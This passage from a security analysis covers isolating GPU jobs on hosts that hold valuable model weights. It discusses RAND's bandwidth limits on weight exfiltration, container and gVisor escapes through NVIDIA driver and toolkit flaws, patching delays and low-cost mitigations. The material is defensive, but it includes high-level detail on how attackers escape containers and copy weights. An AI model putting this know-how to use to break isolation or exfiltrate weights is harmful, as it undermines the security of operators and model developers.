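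| 1 GB a month from one account | 21 years |
| 1 GB a month from each of 50 accounts | 5 months |

The limit per researcher is therefore much weaker if an attacker controls every account. It also conflicts with another of RAND's examples, which limits total output to less than 1% of the weights a year, or 10 GB across all researchers. RAND warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might be dangerous, and copying that much would take a quarter of the time.

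These figures also depend on the GPU driver, because a job that takes over the kernel through the driver can switch off a limit enforced by software on the same server. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for instance a network cable that can carry only a small amount of data. An attacker who controls the server can't increase the cable's capacity.

### Wiz, gVisor's developers and NVIDIA

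Wiz advises designers to "assume a vulnerability" and not to rely on containers without a stronger barrier, such as virtualization. The 2024 toolkit flaw, which also affected gVisor, supports this advice.

gVisor's developers recommend their sandbox as one part of a larger security plan, alongside prompt driver updates. They consider a partial barrier worthwhile because it still protects the host's Linux kernel if an attacker exploits a bug in one of a job's many libraries.

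NVIDIA's advice varies by product. For OpenShell, the company says that GPU access on a remote machine "does not weaken sandbox isolation", but this does not account for driver flaws. Following its instructions for Kata Containers gives much stronger protection because the driver stays off the host.

Wiz and gVisor's developers disagree only partly, since an operator can run gVisor inside a virtual machine. Their advice would differ for someone who can't use virtual machines. In that case gVisor is clearly better than a plain container, and it may be sufficient for a company with little worth stealing. Wiz's standard is the right one for a host with valuable weights.

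### Does a "local" flaw need patching?

In the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an administrator asked whether a "local" flaw needs fixing on a financial customer's isolated network. The administrator hoped to avoid the work because the eleven servers listed run five driver versions from three branches, and every update requires an offline transfer and formal approval.

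If any of those servers runs unreviewed jobs, the answer is yes, because every submitted job already runs locally on the server. For example, Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, reports that an attacker needs only an ordinary user's rights and access to the GPU's device files to exploit CVE-2026-65152. Every GPU job in a plain container has that access.

An isolated network makes it hard for an intruder to send stolen data out, but an intruder could still read another team's files, corrupt a model or hide data in results that someone later carries out. A site that runs only its own reviewed programs could reasonably wait until the next planned maintenance to patch its GPU driver and container toolkit.

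Updating can also require a move to a different driver branch, which usually means more testing. Schock lists fixes for CVE-2026-65152 in branches R580, R595 and R620, but some of the servers in the forum post used R535 or R575 and would have to change branches to get one of those fixes.

### How long a known flaw stays open

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of updates matters. It rests on four assumptions:

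- NVIDIA publishes four bulletins a year that each include a serious driver flaw a job could exploit.
- A fix is available on the day of each bulletin.
- The operator updates every host at the end of a fixed delay.
- The operator installs each fix before the next bulletin appears.

The share of the year in which a known flaw is open is the number of bulletins times the delay in days, divided by 365. The number of bulletins is four, as in 2026, when NVIDIA published driver bulletins in January, May, September and December. The shortest gap between those bulletins was 68 days.

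| Delay | Days with a known flaw open | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 | 33% |
| 21 days, RAND's example for production systems at SL2 | 84 | 23% |
| 7 days, RAND's example for critical updates at SL3 | 28 | 8% |

Cutting the patching delay from 30 days to 7 removes about three-quarters of the exposure. On a busy cluster, patching this quickly means interrupting long training runs or moving them to other servers. gVisor users may also have to wait until nvproxy supports the new driver, and that wait counts towards the delay.

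The calculation leaves out the time before a flaw becomes public. Quarkslab reported its two flaws almost four months before NVIDIA fixed them, and someone else could have found them first. If an attacker found each of the year's four flaws 90 days before its fix, and the bulletins were evenly spaced, even an operator who updated immediately would be exposed for 360 days of the year. RAND's advice for SL3 doesn't rely on updates alone because it assumes that some attackers know of flaws like these before they are fixed.

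The figures also exclude flaws in the toolkit, the hypervisor and Linux, each updated on its own schedule. But an open flaw doesn't always lead to a break-in, because some flaws are very hard to exploit and a job in gVisor can reach only some of them. The percentages measure opportunity, so they are useful for comparing update policies but don't give the probability of an attack.

With passthrough, the percentages apply to each guest's driver and not to the host, so the operator can concentrate on updating the hypervisor quickly.

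### Cheap protection against toolkit flaws

The following measures can reduce the risk from the Container Toolkit without new hardware or slower jobs, but none of them protects the kernel driver.

The published attacks on container toolkits needed control over a container's files or settings before it started. If staff can use only images that the organisation has built or checked, an outsider can't easily prepare such an attack. Researchers can still add their own scripts and libraries once the container is running.

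The operator should also control what a user can add at start-up. A user who can set environment variables and attach a folder of files might be able to supply what the NVIDIAScape attack needed, even if the image is approved.

Switching to the Container Device Interface (CDI) avoids both of the toolkit's mounting flaws, but not every flaw in its hooks. The switch takes little work on hosts with a recent toolkit, though the operator should check that jobs started with Docker's `--gpus` option also use CDI. An operator who runs gVisor through NVIDIA's runtime may have to choose between gVisor and CDI.

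No job should have access to the socket that controls Docker or containerd. Some teams deliberately attach the socket to a container so that a job can build images or start other containers. Removing it makes work less convenient for those teams but doesn't affect anyone else.

This defence is incomplete because the 2024 attack exposed the host's whole file system, including sockets that nobody had attached to the container. Podman can run containers without a permanent privileged service, so a host that uses it may have no such socket. Even then, an attacker who can read the host's files can copy any weights or storage passwords among them, so the operator should keep both off hosts that run unreviewed images.
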